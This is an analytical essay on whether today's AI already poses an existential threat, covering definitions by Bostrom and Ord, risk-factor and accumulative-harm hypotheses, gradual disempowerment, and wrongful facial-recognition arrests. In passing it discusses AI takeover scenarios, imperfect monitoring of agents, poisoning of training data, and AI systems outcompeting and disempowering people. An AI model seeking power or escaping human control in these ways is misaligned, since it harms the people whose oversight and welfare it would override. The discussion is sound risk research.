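# Claims that today's AI is already an existential threat, and why they are disputed

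## What counts as an existential threat, and what is claimed about today's AI

Some writers argue that existing artificial intelligence (AI) systems endanger humanity or its civilisation, and that the danger does not depend on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Others reply that the claim is false if "existential" has the meaning that researchers on human extinction give it, and true only if the word means something else.

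The claim that today's AI is already an existential threat departs from an older worry about machines that nobody had built. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) listed ways humanity might end. The AI on his list was a future superintelligence with badly chosen goals, which might turn the whole solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years at one in ten. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that figure also concerns a system that exceeds human intelligence in every respect. People who say that today's AI is already such a threat therefore need to either describe a different route to the catastrophe or define the catastrophe differently.

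### The definitions of Bostrom and Ord

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. An endurable risk may do enormous damage, but its victims can recover or find ways to cope. A terminal risk kills them, or cripples them for good in ways that take away most of their chance of the life they aspire to. Crossing the two scales gives six kinds of risk, here with Bostrom's own examples:

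| Who is affected | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| A country or a people | Recession | Genocide |
| All of humanity | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk is both global and terminal. Under Bostrom's 2002 definition, its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not qualify either, though it could be terminal for the cities it hit. Bostrom added that calling such disasters endurable does not mean they are acceptable.

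In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) revised the wording to specify that the extinction must be premature and that the lost potential must be for desirable development. Hilary Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that "premature" is needed because humanity cannot outlast the heat death of the universe, so extinction at some date is certain and only an early one is a catastrophe. The 2013 paper also divides existential risks into four classes according to whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Humanity may die out before reaching it, survive but never reach it (for instance, after a collapse without recovery), reach it in a dismally and irreparably flawed way, or reach it without such flaws but ruin its prospects afterwards.

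Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens that potential. Ord names three ways this could happen: extinction, an unrecoverable global collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. New dark ages that eventually end do not qualify. The destruction need not be total. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, requiring only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains", in a passage quoted in a guide to the term by the research group Convergence Analysis.

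Some definitions are narrower and cover only extinction. A United States law of December 2022, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It uses a separate term, "global catastrophic risk", for events that significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay on the website of the technology think tank IEET, describes extinction alone as the more common meaning in the literature.

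### Why permanent collapse and permanent tyranny count

The case for the broader definition begins with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of all people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the wars was far greater, because the survivors of the first could still have a history ahead of them, perhaps a billion years long. Bostrom conservatively estimated that extinction would prevent at least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length if Earth can sustain a billion people at a time for a billion years.

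If extinction is so much worse than other disasters because it destroys the future, then an event that leaves people alive but destroys nearly all of that future is bad for the same reason. Ord described two such events in an interview with the writer Andy Fitch. In one, a catastrophe ruins both civilisation and the environment, so people can never rebuild and must live as foragers permanently. In the other, "a world in chains", a totalitarian regime takes control of the whole globe and confines everyone to extremely narrow lives.

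*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) uses an example to show why existential catastrophe should not be defined only as extinction. Suppose a regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano darkens the sky and the last humans starve. An extinction-only definition would count the eruption as the existential catastrophe but not the takeover, even though the takeover did most of the damage.

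Bostrom's wording also doesn't clearly handle a regime from which escape is unlikely but possible. It seems wrong to call the takeover existential if humanity later escapes, because the loss was not permanent, but it also seems wrong to exclude it, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as any other takeover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore propose to count any event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of the future, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Suppose a free humanity's future has an expected value of V, and the regime leaves a one-in-twenty chance of regaining that future and otherwise almost nothing. The takeover then reduces expected value from V to about V/20. Under this definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe even if humanity later escapes, and the escape counts as a separate, fortunate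 event.

Greaves concedes that "existential" is an odd word for cases that are not obviously about the existence of anything. She also gives a possible reply, which is that these cases concern the existence of a flourishing future for humanity.

### Catastrophe, risk and risk factor

An existential catastrophe is an event, such as an all-out nuclear war after which a much smaller humanity lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never re-emerges (one of Greaves's examples).

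An existential risk is the chance of such an event, and it can be real even if the event never happens. Before the first atomic test, some of those involved feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first existential risk that humans created, because a risk depends on what people know when they have to decide. Likewise, someone can say that AI poses an existential risk today without pointing to a catastrophe already under way. But on this reading any probability above zero is enough, so almost any powerful technology would qualify. The claim about today's AI is worth disputing only if it means that the probability is large enough to matter.

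An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens humanity's response to one, without being such a catastrophe itself. Ord's standard example is a war between great powers. Ord told Fitch that ruling out such a war for the coming century would remove perhaps a tenth of all existential risk. Ord also gives AI as an example, because machines that replace intellectual as well as physical labour might cause mass unemployment, and governments under that strain might turn to radical policies and cope worse with other dangers.

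In the narrow sense, a global catastrophe kills or ruins very many people worldwide but leaves humanity able to recover, as after a conventional world war. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's (2009) review of their 2008 edited book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Their category has no upper limit, so it also includes existential catastrophes. Even in the narrow sense, a great-power war is both a global catastrophe, because of the people it kills, and a risk factor, because of the weapons it may lead governments to build or use.

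### Other uses of the word

Outside this literature "existential" has wider senses, and several versions of the claim about AI rely on them.

- A threat can be existential for a person, when it endangers that person's life or livelihood.
- It can be existential for an institution, such as a democracy, that may cease to function as one.
- It can be existential for a human way of living, when people may lose abilities or habits, such as making their own judgements, that they regard as part of being human.

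Bostrom's table covers some of these cases in its rows for one person and for a people, but he uses the word "existential" only for the last row. Some critics think the wider uses involve equivocation, where an argument seems to work only because a word changes meaning between its steps.

### Four questions to put to any version of the claim

1. Whose existence is at stake? The answer may be a worker, a persecuted minority, a political system or the human species.

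2. What would they lose? Death is one answer. Others are freedom, income, or the means to rebuild after a disaster.

3. Is AI the cause or a contributor? In the older scenarios a superintelligence brings about the catastrophe by its own actions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make a more modest claim: AI that already exists can raise the probability of catastrophes from other sources. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes many smaller AI harms that weaken society until some shock brings it down, a picture at odds with Ord's remark that a catastrophe is a single decisive event.

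4. Is the loss permanent? Bostrom expects that even after a complete collapse people would eventually rebuild, so anyone who predicts a permanent one has to explain why they would not. Certainty is out of reach even afterwards. Someone who lived through an AI-assisted seizure of world power, Greaves notes, could not know whether the new regime would last.

Whether mass surveillance by facial recognition counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how far it spreads and whether it can end. If one government uses it to crush all opposition, the citizens lose their political freedom, and the software is a tool used by the police. This is grave for the people who live there, but it is not an existential catastrophe in Bostrom and Ord's sense, because other countries remain free and the government may one day fall. If the same system covered every country, with no prospect of escape, it would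 be the regime that Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined, and it would count as an existential catastrophe even if it never killed anyone.

### "Current AI" in 2022 and in 2026

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen presented their paper in August 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so "current" refers to the AI of that time. Their examples of AI in use were systems that choose what people see on social networks, facial and voice recognition, and software that tells police where to expect crime. They also mention attempts to read emotions from tiny facial movements. Each of these does one narrow job. Language models, which generate text, already existed, but few people outside the field had used one.

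In December 2026 the label also covers AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. An agent can plan how to reach a goal, write and run programs, look things up online and correct some of its own errors. Agents often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams. Developers' methods for controlling and monitoring agents are still imperfect.

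A claim from 2022 or 2023 that "existing AI" endangers humanity was therefore about much weaker systems, and the abilities of later ones cannot make it true in retrospect. Similarly, a 2022 finding that a language model was no help to a would-be attacker is not evidence about an agent of 2026. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, however, included in "near-term AI" systems under development with a clear path to deployment. They expected that advances over the following decade could make the dangers they described considerably worse, even without AI of human-level generality. The systems of 2026 fall within that decade, so they are a fair test of that part of the hypothesis.

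## The view that today's AI raises the risk of collapse indirectly

Academics who make the most careful case about existing AI keep the strict meaning of "existential". They argue that AI makes other disasters more likely or leaves societies less able to cope with them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make this argument about familiar dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Kasirzadeh applies it to social collapse, describing how many AI harms could weaken a society until a shock destroys it permanently. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss, in which economies and governments stop needing people and then stop serving them.

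### From existing AI to older dangers

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew their hypothesis as a diagram. Arrows run from AI, through its effects on governments, companies and the public, to sources of existential risk that earlier writers had identified. These are nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, natural disasters, a permanent repressive regime, and unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system that matches humans on most tasks but has goals that conflict with theirs.

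Rivalry between states has the widest effect in the diagram. By the two researchers' count, it acts on five of the six sources of risk, and they tentatively call it particularly important to study. Governments that think they are in an AI race may skip safety precautions, which makes a disaster with AGI more likely, and they may neglect other dangers while they compete. If the rivalry leads to a war between great powers, they may use nuclear weapons or develop biological ones. Even if there is no race yet, a widespread belief that China must not win could help to start one.

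In the diagram, cyberwarfare adds to the risk only by worsening this rivalry. The researchers think AI probably helps attackers more than defenders, though they say this is disputed. One reason is that attackers can tamper with the data used to train defensive systems. In an example they cite, including 8% false data in the training of a system that recommended drug doses changed the dose by more than 75% for half the patients. A state that can read its adversary's secrets while protecting its own may also be more willing to strike first with nuclear weapons.

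Large companies can use their power to influence politics. When Australia proposed in 2021 that online platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. Companies with that much leverage can lobby against rules they dislike, and a government that cannot pass rules is less able to handle dangers that require them.

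Social media has a similar effect on politics. The AI systems that choose what each user sees are built to keep people on the site, so they favour content that makes people angry, much of it misleading. More divided voters may elect politicians who are less willing to compromise. More directly, people who believe false claims during a pandemic may refuse masks or vaccines, as many did during COVID-19, and false claims about the climate can delay action. How much such content changes minds is contested.

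Surveillance is the only one of these effects that could lead directly to an existential catastrophe, because it could help create a permanent worldwide tyranny, which would itself be one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think AI almost certainly makes such a tyranny more likely, however small the chance. They still rank surveillance below state rivalry because it affects only one source of risk.

Two more arrows go directly from AI to a danger. People might use AI to design pathogens, an idea the researchers called speculative in 2022. Training AI models also causes carbon emissions. The paper cites an estimate of 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide for a single language model, which is less than a hundred-millionth of the roughly 37 billion tonnes humanity emits each year. The technology industry's total emissions support this link better, at an estimated 3% to 3.6% of the world's greenhouse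 gases in 2020, but AI accounted for only part of that.

An arrow in the diagram means that a route exists, and its colour marks the kind of cause, such as carbon emissions or a great-power war. As the carbon example shows, the diagram does not give the size of the risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their claim a hypothesis, give no probabilities, and describe any ranking by the number of arrows as speculative at best. They also set AI's benefits aside, though they say AI would doubtless help people respond to many of the same dangers.

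They argue that the risk still deserves attention because an existential catastrophe would be so bad that even a tiny reduction in its probability is very valuable. That is a reason to do the research but a poor reason to single out AI, since the same argument applies to any technology that could make nuclear war more likely.

### How much a risk factor adds

In *The Precipice*, Ord measures how much a risk factor contributes to existential risk by subtracting the risk humanity would face with the factor at its lowest level from the risk it faces now.

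Contribution = P(catastrophe, with the factor as it is) − P(catastrophe, with the factor at its lowest)

The numbers in the following example are invented. Each row gives the chance that this danger causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

| Source of the catastrophe | As things are | With existing AI's harmful effects at their lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1.0% | 0.7% |
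| Pandemic | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Climate change | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Unaligned future AI | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Total | 10.0% | 8.0% |

Here the harmful effects of existing AI contribute 2 percentage points, twice the entire risk from nuclear war. Reducing these effects would be one of the most valuable things anyone could do. Yet existing AI has no separate row, because it never ends or cripples humanity by itself. Its 2 points are already included in the other rows, so adding them to the total would count them twice.

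Different invented numbers give a very different result. Suppose AI raises the chance of a great-power war this century from 20% to 21%, one such war in ten becomes a large nuclear war, and one large nuclear war in twenty leads to permanent collapse. AI then adds 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05, or one chance in 20,000, to the risk of collapse by this route. The diagram fits this example as well as it fits the one in the table.

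Nobody has good enough estimates to choose between such numbers. Even for war, which people have studied for far longer than AI, the guesses are very rough. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a guess of between 0.05% and 2% for the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, so the top of the range is forty times the bottom.

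AI's benefits complicate the measurement further. The entry *Existential risk factor* in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki calls anything that makes an existential catastrophe less likely an "existential security factor". Suppose that in the example with the table, existing AI also speeds up vaccine design and disease monitoring, which lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points. Removing existing AI would then lower the risk by 2 points and raise it by 2.5, so the total would go from 10% to 10.5%. AI's harmful effects would still be a risk factor, but AI as a whole would be a security factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen looked only at the harms, so their paper doesn't show whether existing AI makes humanity less safe overall.

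The result also depends on whether "lowest level" means a world without AI or, say, a world with the same AI and better laws. And a broad enough factor can account for almost any amount of risk. Without modern physics there would be no nuclear weapons, so by this measure physics contributes nearly all the risk of nuclear war. Calling AI a risk factor is therefore not very informative until someone names a particular effect of AI and the alternative they are comparing it with.

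### The accumulative hypothesis

In a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Kasirzadeh starts from a split among people who worry about AI. One group studies social harms, such as discrimination, false information and loss of privacy. The other studies existential risk, and they often treat their subjects as unrelated. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Google to speak about its dangers, said that the ethical concerns of the computer scientist Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh argues that social harms might become existentially serious if enough of them act together.

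Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another, to describe four stages of this process.

1. Perturbation. Something goes wrong in one place, such as a software bug in an AI model or an error in a trading program.
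2. Spread through networks. Other systems depend on the faulty one, so the error reaches them too. Automated traders respond to the first bad trade, for instance.
3. Cascade. The effects grow as they spread. When one power station fails, its load moves to others, which may overload and fail in turn. AI systems that build on one another's output can magnify a mistake in a similar way.
4. Threshold. After enough damage, a small push causes a sudden change in the whole, as when a glass under growing pressure shatters.

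The process can also reinforce itself. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, weakening democracy with each cycle.

Perturbations, spread and cascades happen with or without AI. Kasirzadeh cites research on the blackouts of 2003, when failures spread through power grids in North America and Europe. Those events are good evidence that failures in connected systems can cascade, but power was restored, so if anything they count against the idea that a cascade is hard to reverse.

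Kasirzadeh also compares AI harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually trivial but dangerous together. The comparison describes the hypothesis fairly, but climate scientists can measure the gas in the air and the warming it causes, while no similar measure exists for a society's resilience. The paper leaves locating the critical thresholds to other work.

### The "perfect storm" of 2040

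Kasirzadeh illustrates how the stages might lead to catastrophe with a story called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The story is set in 2040, in a world far more automated than today's.

By this point in the scenario, AI agents largely manage homes and industry, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them, because AI systems do their own maintenance and creative work too. The richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of global wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, each with its own technologies and financial system. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and private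 laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.

In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder for governments to restore order. Errors in AI systems that once seemed minor now disrupt healthcare and communications. Each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse irreversibly.

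As of December 2026, fake videos, spyware and automated trading already exist, but no country has lost close to 40% of its jobs to AI, and ordinary life does not depend on AI agents as much as it does in the story. The story therefore describes where existing trends might lead, and it is weak evidence that AI is already an existential threat.

Another weakness is that Kasirzadeh spends many pages on how the harms build up but very few words on why survivors could never rebuild, which is the claim that most needs support. One objection in the paper is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a collapse might be global but not why it would be permanent, and most of the economies that COVID-19 disrupted recovered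 within a few years.

Later writers have kept different parts of the hypothesis. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies it to employment, arguing that less shared prosperity, poorer learning and unequal access to AI could divide societies and set off a chain of effects ending in catastrophe. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) focuses on the harm that builds up through everyday use of AI, which it treats as a different type of risk from existential risk, though one that also deserves sustained attention. This distinction seems sensible, because evidence that harms accumulate is much easier to find than evidence that they accumulate until nobody can repair them.

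### Must a catastrophe be a single event?

Ord's description of existential catastrophe seems to exclude the accumulative hypothesis. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord treats an existential catastrophe as a single event, not several events that add up to a bad outcome. It must be the decisive moment of human history, "the point where we failed".

Kasirzadeh answers that this overlooks another way to reach the same outcome, and that Ord recognises it elsewhere. Ord contrasts nuclear weapons, which arrived suddenly and could destroy suddenly, with climate change, which builds up from the small effects of everyone's choices. Kasirzadeh wants to extend the contrast to AI.

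This view has some precedent. Kulveit and colleagues note that Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included "whimpers", in which humanity's potential or core values slowly erode. Ord has also mentioned a "slow slide into an AI-controlled future", a phrase that appears in the essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*.

The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Kasirzadeh uses nearly the same definition of existential catastrophe as Ord, and the accumulative hypothesis ends with a triggering event after which recovery is impossible. That event could be Ord's decisive moment. The hypothesis adds that the causes may lie in the preceding decades, so people who watch only for a superintelligence would miss them. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, the decisive moment might even come before the trigger, when the damage had destroyed most of the expected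 value of the future.

So the accumulative hypothesis can be true in the strict sense of "existential", but only if the slow damage ends in permanent loss. A society that has only become fragile has not yet suffered that loss.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these institutions have always needed people to do the work. Their argument does not depend on a sudden collapse.

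In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Companies sell what people want because people have money, which most of them get by working. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Even harmful ideologies need people to spread them, so an ideology that destroys the communities that hold it tends to disappear.

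AI that does this work better and more cheaply would weaken all of these protections. This could happen without any AI system seeking power. A company that keeps humans in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human soldiers and officials may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which can ignore their citizens because they live on income such as oil revenue and do not need their taxes. The comparison supports only a tendency, since Norway exports a great deal of oil and is a stable democracy, although it still depends on its people's work and taxes.

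Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, the problem would move from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them, and they would have lost much of their power to keep the payments coming. Losing influence in one area can also weaken the protections in others, as when companies use money from automation to lobby for more of it.

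The process could stop at what the paper calls relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich and comfortable but have little say in what happens. It could also continue to absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure basic necessities, perhaps because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. They might eventually die out. Kulveit and colleagues count even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential. If permanent, it would resemble Ord's inescapable dystopia, though a reader who cares mostly about welfare might not find it dystopian.

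The argument depends on AI improving until machines can compete with people in almost every role. The word "incremental" in the paper's subtitle means that this progress comes without sudden jumps, not that today's AI is enough. Kulveit includes the condition when summarizing the argument in the later essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, which says societies can be expected to become less aligned with human interests "when human cognition ceases to be useful". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the scenario as a flowchart with a similar condition. Capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose their jobs, and they can then no longer afford what they need to survive.

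The AI agents of 2026 make the condition less remote than it was when the paper came out, but economies and armies still rely on very large numbers of people. The paper's examples of existing pressures are mostly incentives: AI companies resist regulation, states compete in AI research, and some people try to make romantic relationships with AI more acceptable. Kulveit and colleagues also say that it is still possible to intervene, which would not be true if the permanent loss had already happened.

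*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, places the danger closer to the present by questioning whether today's institutions serve people well enough to correct their course. If public understanding has already declined, a society may not notice that it is losing control, or may be unable to organise a response. Existing AI could then matter more than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, provided that it caused much of the decline. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on their paper, agrees that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive. But that constraint, too, disappears only after AI makes human labour obsolete.

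### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for treating society as passive. In their scenarios each harm reinforces the next, and almost nobody pushes back hard enough to change the course of events.

History suggests that people would at least try to resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance today in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and Hollywood writers' demands in 2023 for rules on AI. The people who stand to lose their jobs now include many highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the textile workers were. The European Union also regulates AI more strictly than the United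 States, and China's government tightly controls both the technology and public debate about it, so people seem unlikely to gradually lose power in the same way everywhere.

Both accounts have partial defences. Kasirzadeh's illustration of the hypothesis includes temporary recoveries before the collapse, and the paper says that negative feedback, meaning reactions that dampen a disturbance, might contain the process until it reaches a threshold. To explain why people would not notice and stop the process, Kulveit and colleagues say that competition punishes whoever holds back, and that a state with advanced AI could shut down protests before they grew. But they are describing a future state, and its powers are no reason to think that people could not resist the AI of 2026.

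Resistance to AI can also fail or add to the risk. The machine-breakers of the nineteenth century did not stop industrialisation. Jedlička expects that conflict over AI might turn violent, within or between countries, and does not rule out that disempowerment happens anyway. A war over AI would itself be an existential risk factor. Still, the criticism does establish that projecting today's harms forward in a straight line does not produce a valid forecast.

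### From "contributes to" to "already is"

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call existing AI a *potential* risk factor. Their paper alone does not establish that today's AI is already an existential threat.

This view may define "existential threat" too broadly, by including anything that contributes to an existential risk. Air travel spreads pandemics, and cheap computers make it easier to design weapons, but few people would call either an existential threat. If the term covered every contributor, it would no longer distinguish nuclear arsenals from airlines.

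One could reasonably object that a nuclear arsenal also does nothing until people launch it, but the weapons might then be enough to cause the catastrophe. A system that recommends angry posts could lead to one only by worsening another disaster, such as a pandemic or a war, from which humanity never recovered.

A better premise would be that today's AI adds a lot to the risk of collapse. It might then deserve as much attention as a direct threat, whatever people call it. But nobody has the numbers needed to support this premise.

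### What would count against the accumulative hypothesis

A defender of this view could also say that the damage is already accumulating and that the threshold for collapse is near. This is hard to test, because harms may be building up unnoticed even if nothing terrible happens, and a society's recovery from a crisis may be only temporary.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful, and replies that the complexity is an advantage because it gives researchers reason to monitor how harms interact and to look for early warnings. Kasirzadeh adds that computer simulations could refine the hypothesis. These plans are sensible, but whether a simulated society collapses will depend largely on how fast its designers assume it can repair itself.

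The hypothesis would be easier to test if its proponents said in advance what they expect to see. One possible prediction comes from research on ecosystems and the climate, where a system close to a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. If AI is weakening societies, places that rely on it heavily should take longer to recover from power cuts, market crashes or disputed elections than they used to, and longer than similar places that use less AI. If recovery times stayed the same or fell over a decade of growing AI use, that would count against the hypothesis, at least for the AI of that decade. Slower recovery would be evidence of growing fragility, but not that a permanent collapse is coming.

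Kulveit and colleagues are more specific and suggest tracking labour's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much money AI spends without supervision, and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes. They argue that people lose influence as AI takes over more of the work. This central claim would look wrong if labour's share fell sharply and governments still responded to voters for decades.

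Any such test has to distinguish an increase in danger from greater awareness of existing danger. Ord draws this distinction for climate change in a later review of the risks covered in *The Precipice*. Efforts to cut emissions lowered the risk, whereas new evidence about how strongly temperatures respond to emissions showed that the risk had been lower all along. Similarly, an alarming study of AI may reveal a long-standing weakness in societies that AI did not cause.

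Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be right, but the decisive hypothesis is about systems that nobody has built yet, so equal plausibility would not show that the accumulative hypothesis is true of today's systems.

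## The view that AI is already existential for the people it harms

Under Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, social harms become existential only if they add up to a collapse. Other critics of AI think the harms are existential even without a collapse, because they already threaten the existence of the people who suffer them.

### Hinton, Gebru and Whittaker

Hinton made his remark about Gebru in a CNN interview on 2 May 2023. The interviewer asked whether he should have done more to support whistleblowers at Google, which had fired Gebru in 2020 for refusing to withdraw a paper about AI's harm to marginalised people. According to a transcript in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, Hinton called these concerns about existing systems less "existentially serious" than the idea of future machines becoming smarter than people and taking over. He added that a takeover would be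 bad for everyone, so China and the United States might agree to prevent it.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, replied the same week. Whittaker had earlier organised Google employees against a military contract. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, Whittaker called it "stunning" that anyone would say the present harms aren't existential. Whittaker thought Hinton really meant that they were not existential for a millionaire with investments in AI start-ups. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google forced out after Gebru, told O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, that it was a privilege to skip over existing discrimination and worry about something farther off.

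Whittaker gave a fuller argument in an interview with the magazine Slate, which Belshaw quotes at length in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. The argument has roughly four steps.

1. AI systems already threaten or damage the lives of many people, including low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people.
2. The most privileged people do not face these threats.
3. Anyone who takes a risk seriously only when it endangers all of humanity is waiting for a threat that reaches the most privileged person in the world.
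4. Waiting for that treats threats to everyone else as if they did not matter.

The third step is the weakest. Bostrom and Ord's definitions depend on how much of humanity's future is lost, not on the victims' status, so a disease that killed every billionaire and nobody else would not qualify as existential. Extinction would also kill the poorest people, not only the richest. And someone can put extinction in its own category and still act on other harms.

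Whittaker's argument is more convincing as a warning about bias. Most people who advise governments on AI are at little risk of a false arrest or an automated refusal of benefits, and people easily underrate dangers they don't face. This is a good reason to check whether these advisers neglect present harms, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about future ones.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies a similar argument to whole countries. Its authors ask whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy countries make extinction the most important risk, and warn against "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". They do not dismiss existential risk, and think the usual lists of immediate harms also overlook much of what AI could do to poorer countries.

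### The risk of being "excoded"

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to help people harmed by algorithms, borrows the abbreviation "x-risk" from extinction researchers. She told IEEE Spectrum (2024) that the x-risk to worry about is "the x-risk of being excoded", meaning harmed by AI systems.

Buolamwini (2023) gives several examples in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*. A hospital's triage software may leave a patient without care, or a clinical algorithm may rule out a life-saving transplant. Other systems reject applications for loans, jobs or homes.

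Some of these harms can kill without anyone attacking the victim. Buolamwini says that "AI systems can kill us slowly." She borrows the idea of structural violence from the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who used it for the ways institutions hurt people by keeping them from meeting their basic needs. Suppose a program ranks a patient too low on a waiting list, and the patient dies a year later. No one intended the death, and perhaps no one noticed the mistake, but a better ranking would have prevented it.

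Buolamwini says she is not claiming that superintelligent AI is an existential risk, and she calls the idea that sentient systems will destroy humankind a hyperbolic jump. But she wants to keep AI out of weapons, because weapons can kill people without superintelligence.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, object that Buolamwini moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without clearly separating them. They find similar vagueness among people who warn of extinction. The vagueness matters in Buolamwini's case because "excoded" covers both a refused loan and a refused transplant. Almost anyone could be excoded in some way, as Buolamwini acknowledges, so calling someone excoded gives little idea of how badly they were harmed. The claim that AI is existential for individuals is more plausible if it covers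 only the loss of life, liberty or livelihood.

### Documented cases

The best-documented recent cases in the United States involve facial recognition, which compares a picture of a suspect with a database of faces and suggests possible matches. In 2025 police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, after the software linked her to the suspect. She spent six months in jail. Lipps said she had never been to North Dakota, and her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crime. The authorities dropped the charges, and Fargo's police chief later admitted that investigators had made errors (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). Lipps sued in September 2026 and says she still has panic attacks and constantly fears for her safety.

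Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the case the next year, after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit against the detective go ahead, ruling that the police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Osorio points out in his complaint that the department's policy allowed officers to use a face recognition match only as a lead.

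The damage from a wrongful arrest can outlast the time in jail. Kimberlee Williams, whose case is one of two known in Maryland, lost her job because of her arrest and was still trying to recover five years later, according to the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*.

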